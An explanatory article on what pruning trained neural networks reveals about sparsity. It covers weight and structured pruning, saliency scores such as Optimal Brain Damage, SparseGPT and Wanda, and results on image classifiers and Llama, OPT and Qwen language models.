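# What pruning shows about how sparse a trained neural network's computation is

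## What does pruning a trained network test?

Pruning is the removal of parts of a trained neural network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the program's outputs are close to the right answers. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s. Many networks still work after most of these numbers are removed, so researchers also use pruning as an experiment to find out how much of a network is useful. People draw at least three conclusions from this experiment: that a small network is enough for the task, that the original network's computation is sparse, and that the small network explains the original. The first is much easier to support than the others because of how the test works.

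### What there is to remove

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Each weight is the strength of one connection between two units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on the connection it arrived through, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, very often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which is passed to other units. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input.

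Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In convolutional networks that classify images, a unit is a channel, which applies one small pattern of weights at every position in the image. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is processing. Each head has its own weights.

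*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) represents the weights between two layers as a matrix. The two main kinds of pruning are weight pruning, which sets individual entries of the matrix to zero wherever they lie, and structured pruning, which removes whole units, heads or layers. Removing a unit deletes an entire row or column. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten remains.

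### The test, step by step

A trained network is a function f(x; W), where x is the input and W is the full list of weights. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) defines pruning as turning f(x; W) into f(x; M ⊙ W′). The mask M is a list with a 0 for each removed weight and a 1 for each kept weight, and ⊙ multiplies M and W′ entry by entry. The prime on W′ means that the kept weights may have different values from the ones they had in the original network.

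Nearly all the methods in the 81 papers that Blalock and colleagues surveyed follow the same order:

1. Train the network until it stops improving.
2. Give every part a score. The simplest score for a weight is its distance from zero, and removing the weights closest to zero is magnitude pruning.
3. Remove the share of parts with the lowest scores.
4. Retrain the survivors, or leave them as they are.
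5. Measure performance on examples that played no role in training.

One-shot pruning removes the whole share of weights at once, with or without retraining afterward. Other methods repeat the cycle of pruning and retraining many times with small cuts, or prune during the initial training. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), pruning during training gives consistently stronger results but requires more computation. Retraining also makes the result harder to interpret, because the surviving weights can take over functions that the removed weights performed.

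For an image classifier, the measure in step 5 is usually accuracy, the percentage of images that the network labels correctly. For a language model, it is often perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next words.

Repeating the test at many sparsities gives a pruning curve, which plots performance against the share of weights kept, with one point per measurement. Blalock and colleagues argue that only a whole curve describes a pruning method properly, since every method trades size against quality. Most papers in their survey reported at most three points per curve, and often just one.

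### How the accepted loss sets the answer

Take an invented network with a million weights that labels 94.0% of its test images correctly. Its pruning curve has five points:

| Weights kept | Accuracy | Loss against the full network |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.0% | none |
| 50% | 94.0% | 0.0 points |
| 20% | 93.2% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 91.4% | 2.6 points |
| 5% | 84.0% | 10.0 points |

The share of weights that counts as necessary depends on how much loss is acceptable. Here it is 50% if no loss is acceptable, 20% with a tolerance of 1 point, and 10% with a tolerance of 3 points. So "half the weights are unnecessary" and "nine tenths of the weights are unnecessary" can both be honest reports on the same network. The answer also depends on which percentages were tested. Nobody tried keeping 30% of the weights here, and that might also have caused no loss.

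In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) define a network's "prune potential" as the largest share of it that a given method can remove without raising the error by more than a tolerance δ, which they set at 0.5 percentage points. Trying other tolerances changed the values but not the trends they were studying.

How much the choice of tolerance matters depends on the shape of the curve. If accuracy stays flat and then falls sharply, a tolerance of half a point and one of 3 points give nearly the same answer. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) pruned small image networks in 5,000 equal steps and retrained after every step. A four-layer network that classified handwritten digits with 97.03% accuracy kept most of its performance until fewer than 1% of its connections remained, and then collapsed. On a harder set of Japanese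 characters, the same design started at 86.06% and declined earlier and more gradually, with the sharp fall when about 1.2% of connections remained.

In other experiments, accuracy falls almost from the start. *PruneX* (2025) reports structured pruning of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on the small-image collection CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from a baseline of 85.96% by more than 1 point when a fifth of the network was removed, by about 3.8 points at 40% and by about 4.6 points at 50%. So less than a fifth of this network is removable if the tolerance is 1 point, but at least half is if the tolerance is 5 points. The two experiments differ in nearly everything, including the task, the network and the kind of part removed, so comparing them doesn't show which network was more redundant. *PruneX* also notes that gentler pruning or longer retraining might have saved some of the lost accuracy.

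The share of weights a network can lose also depends on the test images. Liebenwein and colleagues pruned two image classifiers, VGG16 and WRN16-8, and found that each could lose 98% of its weights and stay within the half-point margin on ordinary test images. On images with added noise, blur or bad weather, WRN16-8 could lose 95.7% on average, and VGG16 only 80.9%. A "necessary share" therefore means little unless it is reported with the pruning method, tolerance and test set.

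### Why a success proves more than a failure

Suppose a network still meets the chosen standard with only 100,000 of its million weights. Then 100,000 is an upper bound on the number of weights it needs, which anyone can verify by running the pruned network. The result doesn't show whether 50,000 would also have been enough.

Suppose someone then tries 50,000 and the network fails. This rules out only one mask, chosen by one scoring rule, with one course of retraining (or none). Another mask of the same size might have worked, and nobody can try them all. Even with just 100 weights, there are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10. Cleverer search methods are limited too. *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) points out that finding the best mask and the best weights together is NP-complete, even for a problem as simple as least-squares fitting. No known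 algorithm for NP-complete problems avoids an explosion in running time as the problem grows.

*Sparsest Models Elude Pruning* (Zhang and Papyan, 2024) uses a task small enough to show how far ordinary pruning can fall short. A four-layer network, at most 16 units wide, receives the two coordinates of a point and has to decide which arm of an angular spiral the point lies on. The paper compares nine pruning algorithms with a search that first finds the smallest workable number of units per layer and then tries out masks within those widths. The best pruning algorithm needed 44 weights to pass 95% accuracy, while the search needed 30.

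Zhang and Papyan also found networks with fewer than 30 weights that met the accuracy target. When they gave the pruning algorithms the best layer width in advance, one algorithm met the target with 29 weights. When they restarted their search from the most favourable starting values, it found a network with 26. The task therefore requires far fewer than 44 weights. At a stricter target of 99.5% accuracy, the search had 266,004,066 candidate masks left after all its shortcuts, and Zhang and Papyan were able to test only 63,208 of them. They say that their search may also have missed the sparsest network.

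The search trained each masked network from scratch rather than pruning one that already worked. The 26 weights are therefore an upper bound on how many this kind of network needs for the task, not a measure of how many any particular trained network was using. Ordinary pruning results have a similar limitation. *Weight Pruning via Adaptive Sparsity Loss* (2020) recommends comparing each pruned network with a thinner dense one, trained normally with the same number of weights. On the CIFAR image collections, much thinner versions of WRN-16-8 trained without loss of accuracy. If the thin network does as well as the pruned one, the pruning result may show only that the original network was larger than the task required.

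Could theory supply the missing lower bound? Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, attempt it with geometry. Around the trained weights lies a region in which the loss (the error that training minimises) is at most ε higher than before. A pruned network is acceptable if it lands inside that region. With D weights in all, their estimate of the smallest share that must stay is

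ρ = 1 − (1/D) · Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

The sum runs over D directions in which the weights can move. R is the distance that pruning moves them, which is the combined size of the removed weights, and rᵢ is how far they can move in direction i before the loss rises by ε. In directions where the loss hardly changes, rᵢ is large, so the term is close to 1 and the minimum share drops. Removing smaller weights also lowers the minimum share, because it makes R smaller. A larger tolerance ε lowers it too, because it increases every rᵢ.

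The predictions were close to what Zhang and colleagues measured on eight combinations of network and dataset. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the predicted and measured shares of weights kept were both 0.8%, and for ResNet50 on a larger image collection they were 2.6% and 2.9%. The predicted minimum is an estimate rather than a strict lower bound, since the measured share was slightly below it in three of the eight cases (1.7% against 2.1% in the widest gap). The estimate treats the loss as a smooth bowl around the trained weights, and all eight networks were trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The calculation also doesn't cover networks whose weights move far from their original values during retraining.

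### Four meanings of "sparse"

The claim that "only a small part of the network does useful work" can mean at least four things, and a network can be sparse in one of these senses and dense in the others. Even a tight bound on the number of weights would address only one of them.

A network's computation could be sparse in the sense that the network needs few weights overall, which weight pruning tests directly. It could also be sparse in the sense that the network needs few units. Needing few weights doesn't imply this, because a unit that has lost nine tenths of its connections is still a working unit. For example, Liebenwein and colleagues could remove 85.8% of the weights of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet dataset, within their half-point margin. When they removed whole channels instead, they reached only 13.7%.

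A third reading is that only a few parts of the network may be active on any one image or sentence, with different parts active on the next. Pruning cannot detect this kind of sparsity because it removes the same weights for every input, a point *Sparsing Law* (2024) stresses. The clearest example is a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into blocks called "experts" and designed to send each input through only a few of them. *Vortex* (2026) describes this as a coarse form of input-dependent sparsity. Most experts are idle at any moment, but each may be indispensable for some input.

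In ordinary language models few activations are exactly zero, so here too, measuring sparsity requires deciding how much performance loss to accept. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activations to zero, selecting them separately for each input, without retraining the model. They defined critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps 99% of its original performance. It tended to rise with model size across the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested, and it varied considerably between tasks.

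The last reading is that each task a language model performs, such as choosing between "is" and "are", may depend on only a few of its parts. Researchers test this by ablation, which means replacing a part's activity with zero, its average over many inputs, or some other value, and seeing what changes. (Pruning a unit amounts to ablating it to zero on every input.) If a small set of parts still reproduces the network's behaviour on the task while all the others are ablated, that set is a circuit for the task. Its size is again an upper bound on how many parts the task needs under that ablation, because a smaller circuit may exist. But a small circuit is weak evidence that the network as a whole could be small. Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads and performs fifty tasks, each of which depends on a different 20 heads. Each circuit would contain only 2% of the heads, but the model would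 need all 1,000 to perform every task.

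## How many single weights can be removed?

There are too many possible sets of weights to test removing each one, so weight pruning uses a score to estimate which weights can be removed. A bad score makes a network look as if it needs nearly all its weights. For example, magnitude pruning ruins one large language model at just over 30% sparsity, while a better method removes half of the same model's weights with almost no damage.

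### Why small weights can matter

Magnitude pruning is quick and needs no data because it scores each weight by its absolute value, |w|. But a connection contributes its weight multiplied by its input, and the score leaves out the input.

Suppose a unit adds two weighted inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first weight is 0.1 and its input has a typical size (the square root of the average squared value) of 20. The second weight is 1.0 and its input has a typical size of 0.5. The first connection typically contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 to the output, and the second 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because 0.1 is smaller than 1.0, which typically causes a larger error than removing the second.

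Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed scoring a weight by its saliency, the rise in training error that deleting it would cause. Measuring this directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and running the network again. They estimated it instead from the shape of the error around the trained weights. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δwᵢ, the error E changes by

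δE = Σ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ + smaller terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error as weight i changes, and Hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes. The third sum runs over pairs of different weights, and Hᵢⱼ is how much changing one weight changes the slope for the other. The full table of H values is the Hessian.

Le Cun and colleagues then made three approximations. Training has reached a minimum, so the slopes are zero. The error surface is close to a smooth bowl, so the smaller terms can go. And the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs, so the pair terms can go too. Deleting weight i means δwᵢ = −wᵢ, which leaves

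saliency of weight i = ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

For the invented unit, let E be half the average squared error. The curvature for each weight is then the average square of its input, which is 400 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. The saliencies are ½ × 400 × 0.1² = 2.0 and ½ × 0.25 × 1.0² = 0.125. Optimal Brain Damage therefore removes the second weight and keeps the first, which magnitude pruning would have removed.

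Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten zip-code digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. The predicted error matched the actual error until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30%. With retraining, they could delete about 60% with almost no change in performance on the training or test examples.

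### When weights depend on each other

Past the 30% mark, the actual error rose above the prediction, partly because the method drops the pair terms. Suppose a unit has two identical inputs of typical size 1, with weights +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so the output is always zero. Deleting either weight alone breaks the cancellation, and each has a saliency of ½. Optimal Brain Damage therefore predicts that deleting both will raise the error by 1, but the output stays at zero and the error does not change.

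Adding saliencies can also underestimate the increase in loss. If both weights are +0.5, each has a saliency of 0.125, so the predicted increase from deleting both is 0.25. The actual increase is 0.5, because each saliency measures the effect of deleting one weight while the other stays in place.

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the pair terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, asks how far the error would rise if weight q went to zero and all the other weights moved to compensate as well as they could. The answer uses the inverse of the Hessian, H⁻¹:

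saliency of weight q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

change in all weights = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

If the pair terms are all zero, the first formula reduces to the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage. If every weight also has the same curvature, the formula ranks weights by magnitude, so magnitude pruning amounts to assuming that the error surface is equally curved in every direction. But Hassibi and Stork found large pair terms in every problem they examined.

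When two inputs are identical, the Hessian has no inverse, but Hassibi and Stork add a tiny constant to its diagonal, which makes it invertible. If the weights on these inputs are +1 and −1, the formulas then give each weight a saliency of almost zero. Deleting the first weight moves the second from −1 to nearly 0, which shows that both can be removed.

In their smallest experiment, a network with nine weights had learned XOR, which is to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Magnitude pruning deleted one weight and Optimal Brain Damage deleted another, and after either deletion the network could not relearn the task. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a third weight, adjusted the rest and kept the error at zero. Someone who had scored the weights only by the two simpler rules might have wrongly concluded that the network needed all nine.

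Interactions between neurons matter too. In *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) ranked the neurons of small digit classifiers once, then deleted them starting with the lowest-ranked. Performance began to fall immediately, even when they ranked the neurons by switching off each one and measuring the damage.

### Scores for networks with billions of weights

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. That was about 6.5 million entries for the zip-code network, and it would be about 49 billion billion for a model with 7 billion weights. Pruning methods for large language models avoid a matrix this large by treating each layer as a separate problem.

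Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, feed 128 passages of ordinary web text through the model and record the inputs X that reach each layer. For a layer with weights W, they look for a mask M and new weights Ŵ that keep the following quantity small:

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

The error for one layer is the squared difference between its outputs before and after pruning. These outputs are weighted sums, so the error is exactly quadratic in the weights, and the formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon apply without a quadratic approximation. The Hessian is also far smaller, with one row per input to the layer, and all units in the layer share it.

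SparseGPT works through the columns of the weight matrix from left to right, in blocks of 128. Each column holds the weights on one input. In each block, the method scores the weights, sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero and adjusts the weights further right to make up for the error. Because the order is fixed, all the units can reuse the same calculations. The method took about four hours on one graphics processor to prune a model with 175 billion weights.

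A simpler rule leaves the surviving weights alone. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which scores the weight from input j to unit i as

|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of input j over the sample text. Each unit then loses the same share of its incoming weights. For the invented unit with two inputs, the three rules compare as follows:

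| Rule | Score of the 0.1 weight | Score of the 1.0 weight | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 2.0 | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Wanda | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The last two rules agree because, for a linear unit with squared error, the Optimal Brain Damage score is half the square of the Wanda score. Sun and colleagues also show that dropping the pair terms from SparseGPT's score leaves the square of Wanda's. Wanda therefore ignores interactions between weights, as Optimal Brain Damage does. If two identical inputs had weights of +1 and −1, it would rate both weights as useful even though their contributions cancel.

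Input size matters a lot in language models because a few of their activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Its perplexity was 5.68 before pruning, and magnitude pruning within each layer raised it to 17.29. When they compared weights only with others on the same input, so that input size could not affect the ranking, magnitude pruning raised it to 8.86. Most of the damage therefore came from comparing weights whose inputs differed greatly in size. Wanda raised perplexity to 7.26.

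### What the early image results counted

Modern interest in pruning owes much to *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015). Han, Tran and colleagues removed the weights with the smallest magnitudes from two ImageNet classifiers and retrained the remaining weights. This reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy.

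Pruning without retraining could remove only about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy fell. A single round of pruning and retraining reduced the network to a fifth of its original size, and repeated rounds reduced it to a ninth. The ninefold reduction is therefore better evidence of how small the network could become with retraining than of how much of it was in use when the original training stopped.

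The share of weights that can be removed also varies widely between layers. Han and colleagues removed 92% of VGG-16's weights, mostly from its last three layers, which hold about 90% of the weights and connect every unit to every unit of the layer before. They kept about 5% of the weights in those three layers, but about a third of those in the convolutional layers. In AlexNet's first layer, which receives the image itself, they kept 84%.

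### Language models at 50% to 70% sparsity

Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so most of the evidence on these models comes from one-shot pruning without retraining. Plain magnitude pruning can usually remove half the weights of a small image classifier with little harm, but Frantar and Alistarh found that this isn't true of large language models. On OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and failed completely beyond 30%. At 50%, it raised perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000. Their method, SparseGPT, gave a perplexity of 8.21 at the same sparsity, slightly better than the full model, and could reach 60% with only a minor loss of accuracy.

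These percentages cover the large weight matrices inside the model. Pruning skips the first layer, which turns words into numbers, and the last, which turns numbers back into word predictions. In the LLaMA models, those inner matrices hold about 99% of the weights.

More recent tests give a less generous picture. Their subjects are still mostly Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, released in 2023 and 2024. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports Wanda's results on Llama-2-7B at several sparsities, measured on Wikipedia text:

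| Weights removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| none | 5.47 |
| 50% | 6.92 |
| 60% | 10.79 |
| 70% | 77.08 |

At 70% sparsity, perplexity is about 14 times that of the full model. Llama-2-13B's perplexity rises similarly, from 5.97 to 8.39 to 45.19. Methods that prune gradually and adapt the model along the way do much better at 70% sparsity and above.

*OPTIMA* (2025) applied Wanda to the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Removing half the weights raised perplexity from 2.81 to 5.70 and lowered average accuracy on six tasks from 70.35% to 67.04%. Removing 60% raised perplexity to 8.04 and lowered accuracy to 60.74%. Wanda could therefore remove half of this model's weights within a tolerance of 5 percentage points of accuracy, but not within one point, and removing 60% exceeded both tolerances.

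*OPTIMA*'s own method keeps Wanda's mask and recalculates the surviving weights. At 60% sparsity, this raised accuracy slightly, to 61.37%, but also worsened perplexity slightly, to 8.26.

At least part of the break between 60% and 70% comes from the scoring rule rather than the models. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 70% with Wanda and got a perplexity of 84.50. Adjusting the surviving weights layer by layer lowered it to 29.65, still about five times that of the full model. *UniPruning* (2025) found that both magnitude pruning and Wanda collapsed at 70%, while a rule called RIA degraded less. The paper's own method, which combines layer-by-layer scores with feedback from the whole model, kept perplexity within a reasonable range on every architecture tested.

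*ROSE* (2026) changes the order in which SparseGPT handles the weights, which lowered perplexity from 203.45 to 172.14 on LLaMA3-8B at 80% sparsity. Neither model would be usable, but the gap shows that SparseGPT had not found the best mask and weights at that sparsity.

### Do larger models have more to spare?

Frantar and Alistarh found that removing half the weights harms larger OPT models less. Pruning with SparseGPT raised perplexity from 27.66 to 36.85 in the smallest model, which has 125 million weights. Perplexity rose from 12.47 to 13.48 in the model with 2.7 billion weights and did not rise in the one with 66 billion. They suspect that the larger models have more weights than they need, but they did not test this. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trend in structured pruning, with smaller losses for larger Qwen3 models.

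The LLaMA results are harder to read. These are Sun and colleagues' figures for Wanda at 50% sparsity, with accuracy averaged over seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, pruned | Perplexity, full | Perplexity, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99% | 54.21% | 5.68 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.59% | 59.33% | 5.09 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-30B | 65.38% | 63.60% | 4.77 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA-65B | 66.97% | 66.67% | 3.56 | 4.57 |

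The loss of accuracy from pruning shrinks steadily as the models get larger, until it almost disappears. The rise in perplexity shrinks only up to the 30B model, where it is 10%. For the 65B model it is 28%, the same as for the 7B model. Llama-2-70B's perplexity also rises by 28%, although its accuracy barely changes, from 67.08% to 67.03%. So half of a large model's weights are unnecessary for these multiple-choice tasks, but removing them makes the model clearly worse at predicting text.

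Longer training might reduce the share of weights that can be removed, since a model that has learned more from its data may have fewer idle weights. Results from the Llama models hint at this. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on several times as much text as Llama 2, and removing half the weights from the 70-billion-weight versions lowered Llama 3.1's average accuracy by 3.3 points and Llama 2's by almost nothing. But the models differ in other ways, and the two averages cover different tasks. None of these experiments isolates the effect of training length. A proper test would prune copies of a single model saved at different points in its training.

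A pruned model should also be compared with a smaller unpruned one. LLaMA-65B with half its weights removed has about as many weights left as the full LLaMA-30B, and it does better on both accuracy (66.67% against 65.38%) and perplexity (4.57 against 4.77). The half-sparse LLaMA-13B does slightly worse than the full LLaMA-7B on both. The half-sparse Llama-2-13B has better accuracy than the full Llama-2-7B but worse perplexity. Overall, a large model with half its weights removed performs about as well as a dense model of half the size, which is roughly what one would expect if the removed weights had contributed something to the model's performance.

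### How far theory can predict the limit

The formula from Zhang and colleagues uses the size of the removed weights and the curvature of the loss to estimate the smallest share of weights that must stay. They call this share the "pruning ratio" and define it as k/D, where k is the number of weights kept and D the total. Many other papers use the same term for the share removed, so a "pruning ratio of 2%" can mean that 2% of the weights were kept or that 2% were removed.

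The derivation treats a network's D weights as the coordinates of a point in D-dimensional space. The region of acceptable loss around the trained network is roughly a stretched ball. The networks that use only a chosen set of k weights form a flat, k-dimensional slice through the same space. Pruning to those k weights is possible if the slice meets the region.

By a theorem from convex geometry, whether a randomly turned slice meets the region depends on the region's effective dimension, which is based on how wide the region looks from the pruned network's position. The slice will almost certainly meet the region if this dimension plus k is more than D, and almost certainly miss it if the sum is less. The smallest workable k is therefore D minus the effective dimension, and dividing that by D gives the minimum share.

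Each term rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²) in the formula is what one direction adds to the effective dimension. If the weights can move three times as far in that direction as pruning moves them (rᵢ = 3R), the direction adds 0.9, and if they can move only a third as far, 0.1. Curvature enters through

rᵢ = √(2ε / λᵢ)

where λᵢ is the curvature in direction i and ε is the accepted rise in loss. Four times the curvature halves the distance. A flat loss surface therefore leaves more room for pruning, and Zhang and colleagues derive a guarantee from the total curvature: if it is low enough, the minimum share must be small. The guarantee doesn't work in reverse. One extremely steep direction can make the total curvature huge, but it accounts for only one of D terms, so the network may still be easy to prune.

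The predictions came within about half a percentage point of the measured shares, but the shares are so small that this can be a large relative error. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the predicted share was 1.5% and the measured share was 2.0%, so the network needed a third more weights than predicted.

Zhang and colleagues reached these sparsities in a single pruning step, without retraining, because the penalty they used in training had already pushed most weights close to zero. They note that their upper and lower limits may differ if the removed weights are larger. The results are therefore good evidence about networks trained to be sparse, but weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

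The formula also may not carry over to language models, because it uses only the combined size of the removed weights and ignores which directions they point in. It therefore always favours magnitude pruning. In the invented unit above, removing the 0.1 weight gives R = 0.1 and removing the 1.0 weight gives R = 1.0, so the formula favours removing the 0.1 weight. The actual increases in error are 2.0 and 0.125, respectively. The formula ignores direction because the theorem uses a randomly turned slice, whereas a real mask always lines up with particular weights. This may matter little in a network whose removed weights are all nearly zero, but it would matter in the language models where magnitude pruning fails.

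### Weights that remain but do nothing

At very high sparsity, a network often doesn't use all the weights that survive pruning, though the counts so far include them. If a unit has lost all its outgoing weights, its remaining incoming weights can't affect the output, even though they aren't zero. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) calls the share of zero weights direct sparsity. It proposes an alternative, effective sparsity, which also counts weights that pruning has cut off from the input or the output.

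In their example, pruning removes 11 of a network's 21 connections, so direct sparsity is 11/21, or 52%. But five of the ten remaining connections lead into or out of units that are no longer on any working path. Only the other five still contribute, so effective sparsity is 16/21, or 76%.

Most of the weights that remain after pruning can be inactive. LeNet-300-100 is a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and ten outputs. When Vysogorets and Kempe removed 99% of its weights at random, only about a tenth of the remaining weights were still active, or about one in a thousand of the original weights.

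Suppose 99% of the weights are removed at random. Each of the 100 units in the second hidden layer has ten outgoing weights, and the chance that all ten are removed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Only about ten of these units therefore stay connected to the output. A unit in the first hidden layer needs a connection to at least one of those ten, and about 90% of first-layer units have none. By this rough calculation, only about 250 of the roughly 2,660 remaining weights lie on a path from input to output.

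Methods more careful than random pruning can also leave many inactive weights. On every architecture Vysogorets and Kempe tested, LAMP, a variant of magnitude pruning that adjusts the sparsity of each layer, reached a point where at least nine in ten surviving weights were inactive. Two other methods, SynFlow and an iterative version of SNIP, left almost no inactive weights. Both prune in many small steps and give a disconnected weight a score of zero, so the next step removes it.

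SynFlow looked much better than its rivals at extreme sparsity when researchers counted zeros, but much of that advantage disappeared when Vysogorets and Kempe counted only active weights. Dead weights can be deleted without changing the network's output, so counting every surviving weight also overestimates how many the network needs. Zhang and colleagues kept 0.8% of the weights in VGG16, a level of sparsity at which this gap can appear, so the number of active weights may have been lower still.

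The correction should be negligible for language models at 50% to 70% sparsity. Vysogorets and Kempe found that direct and effective sparsity stay close until only between a tenth and a hundredth of a network's weights remain, and a language model at 70% sparsity still has 30% of its weights. Wanda also removes the same share of incoming weights from every unit, so no unit loses all its inputs.

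## Does the answer change when neurons, layers or directions are counted?

Structured pruning removes whole groups of weights, so pruning weights individually could produce any of the same networks. At the same sparsity and with the same retraining, the best weight mask is therefore at least as good as the best structured mask. It is usually much better, because each group mixes useful and useless weights.

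Suppose a layer has 10 units with 10 incoming weights each, and only one weight in each unit matters. Weight pruning can remove the other 90 weights without hurting performance, but removing even one unit would hurt it. The layer is therefore 90% redundant when counted in weights but not redundant at all when counted in units.

### Removing units

Engineers accept this drawback because ordinary chips run a smaller dense network faster but gain little from scattered zeros. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) describes Putri, a pruning method for transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. Each transformer layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP, which has one wide row of ordinary units.

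Putri scores each MLP unit by the total squared size of its activations over a sample of text and removes the units with the lowest scores. It then recalculates the outgoing weights of the remaining units to keep the MLP's output as close as possible to the original, before moving to the next layer. Unlike magnitude pruning, which considers a weight's size but not the size of its input, Putri's score ignores the outgoing weights, so a unit with large activations gets a high score even if the rest of the network hardly uses it.

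For attention heads, Putri works by trial and error. It removes each head in turn, measures perplexity and deletes the heads whose absence does the least harm. In recent Llama and Qwen models several heads share some of their weights, and the method removes these heads as a group. Perplexity on Wikipedia text still rises steeply:

| Model | Full model | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
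| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.41 | 39.25 | 163 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.97 | 108.2 | 1,441 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.75 | 40.97 | 309.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.64 | 18.19 | 124.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.59 | 15.16 | 44.66 |

Removing half of Llama-3.1-8B this way multiplied its perplexity by six. Using Wanda to remove half the individual weights of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity by only about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the gap is wide. Larger models again lose less. At 50% sparsity, perplexity increased fivefold in the smallest Qwen3 model and doubled in the largest.

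Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues also say that their method makes 95% structured sparsity possible. However, Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 1,696 at that level, so the result doesn't show that 5% of the model is enough for useful work. Several competing methods do worse, returning infinite or invalid values.

### Attention heads that are only redundant one at a time

Two studies from 2019 made the redundancy of attention heads well known. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off heads in trained models without retraining them. In an English-to-French translation model, they removed each of the 96 heads in the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) on its own. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly,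 and half of those improved it.

Each test removed one head and left the other 95 in place, so the results don't show that 88 of the heads are idle. If two heads do the same job, the model can lose either one but not both. When Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder's heads together, BLEU fell from about 36 to about 30.

To choose which heads to remove together, they gave each head h a switch ξₕ, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and scored the head by

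Iₕ = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξₕ|

where L is the model's error on one example. The score estimates how strongly the error reacts when someone starts to turn the head down. The absolute value matters because a head may help on some examples and hurt on others, and without it these effects would cancel in the average. Removing heads in this order across the whole translation model, they could take out 20% before quality dropped noticeably. In BERT, an early language model that they had adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could take out 40%. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply.

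Removing heads from the layers that connect the translation model's encoder and decoder did much more damage. Reducing the last of these layers from 16 heads to its single best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, while most other layers could individually drop to one head with little effect.

Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller translation model at different stages of its training. After one or two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, so all the heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the BLEU score. More training therefore made this model's heads easier to remove. In the Llama comparison, more training seemed to make single weights harder to remove, so training length may not have one general effect on redundancy.

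Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, kept training the model while they pruned its heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, and added a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Each gate ended up almost fully open or closed, and a heavier penalty closed more of them. An English–Russian model with 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its full performance with only 10 of them. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

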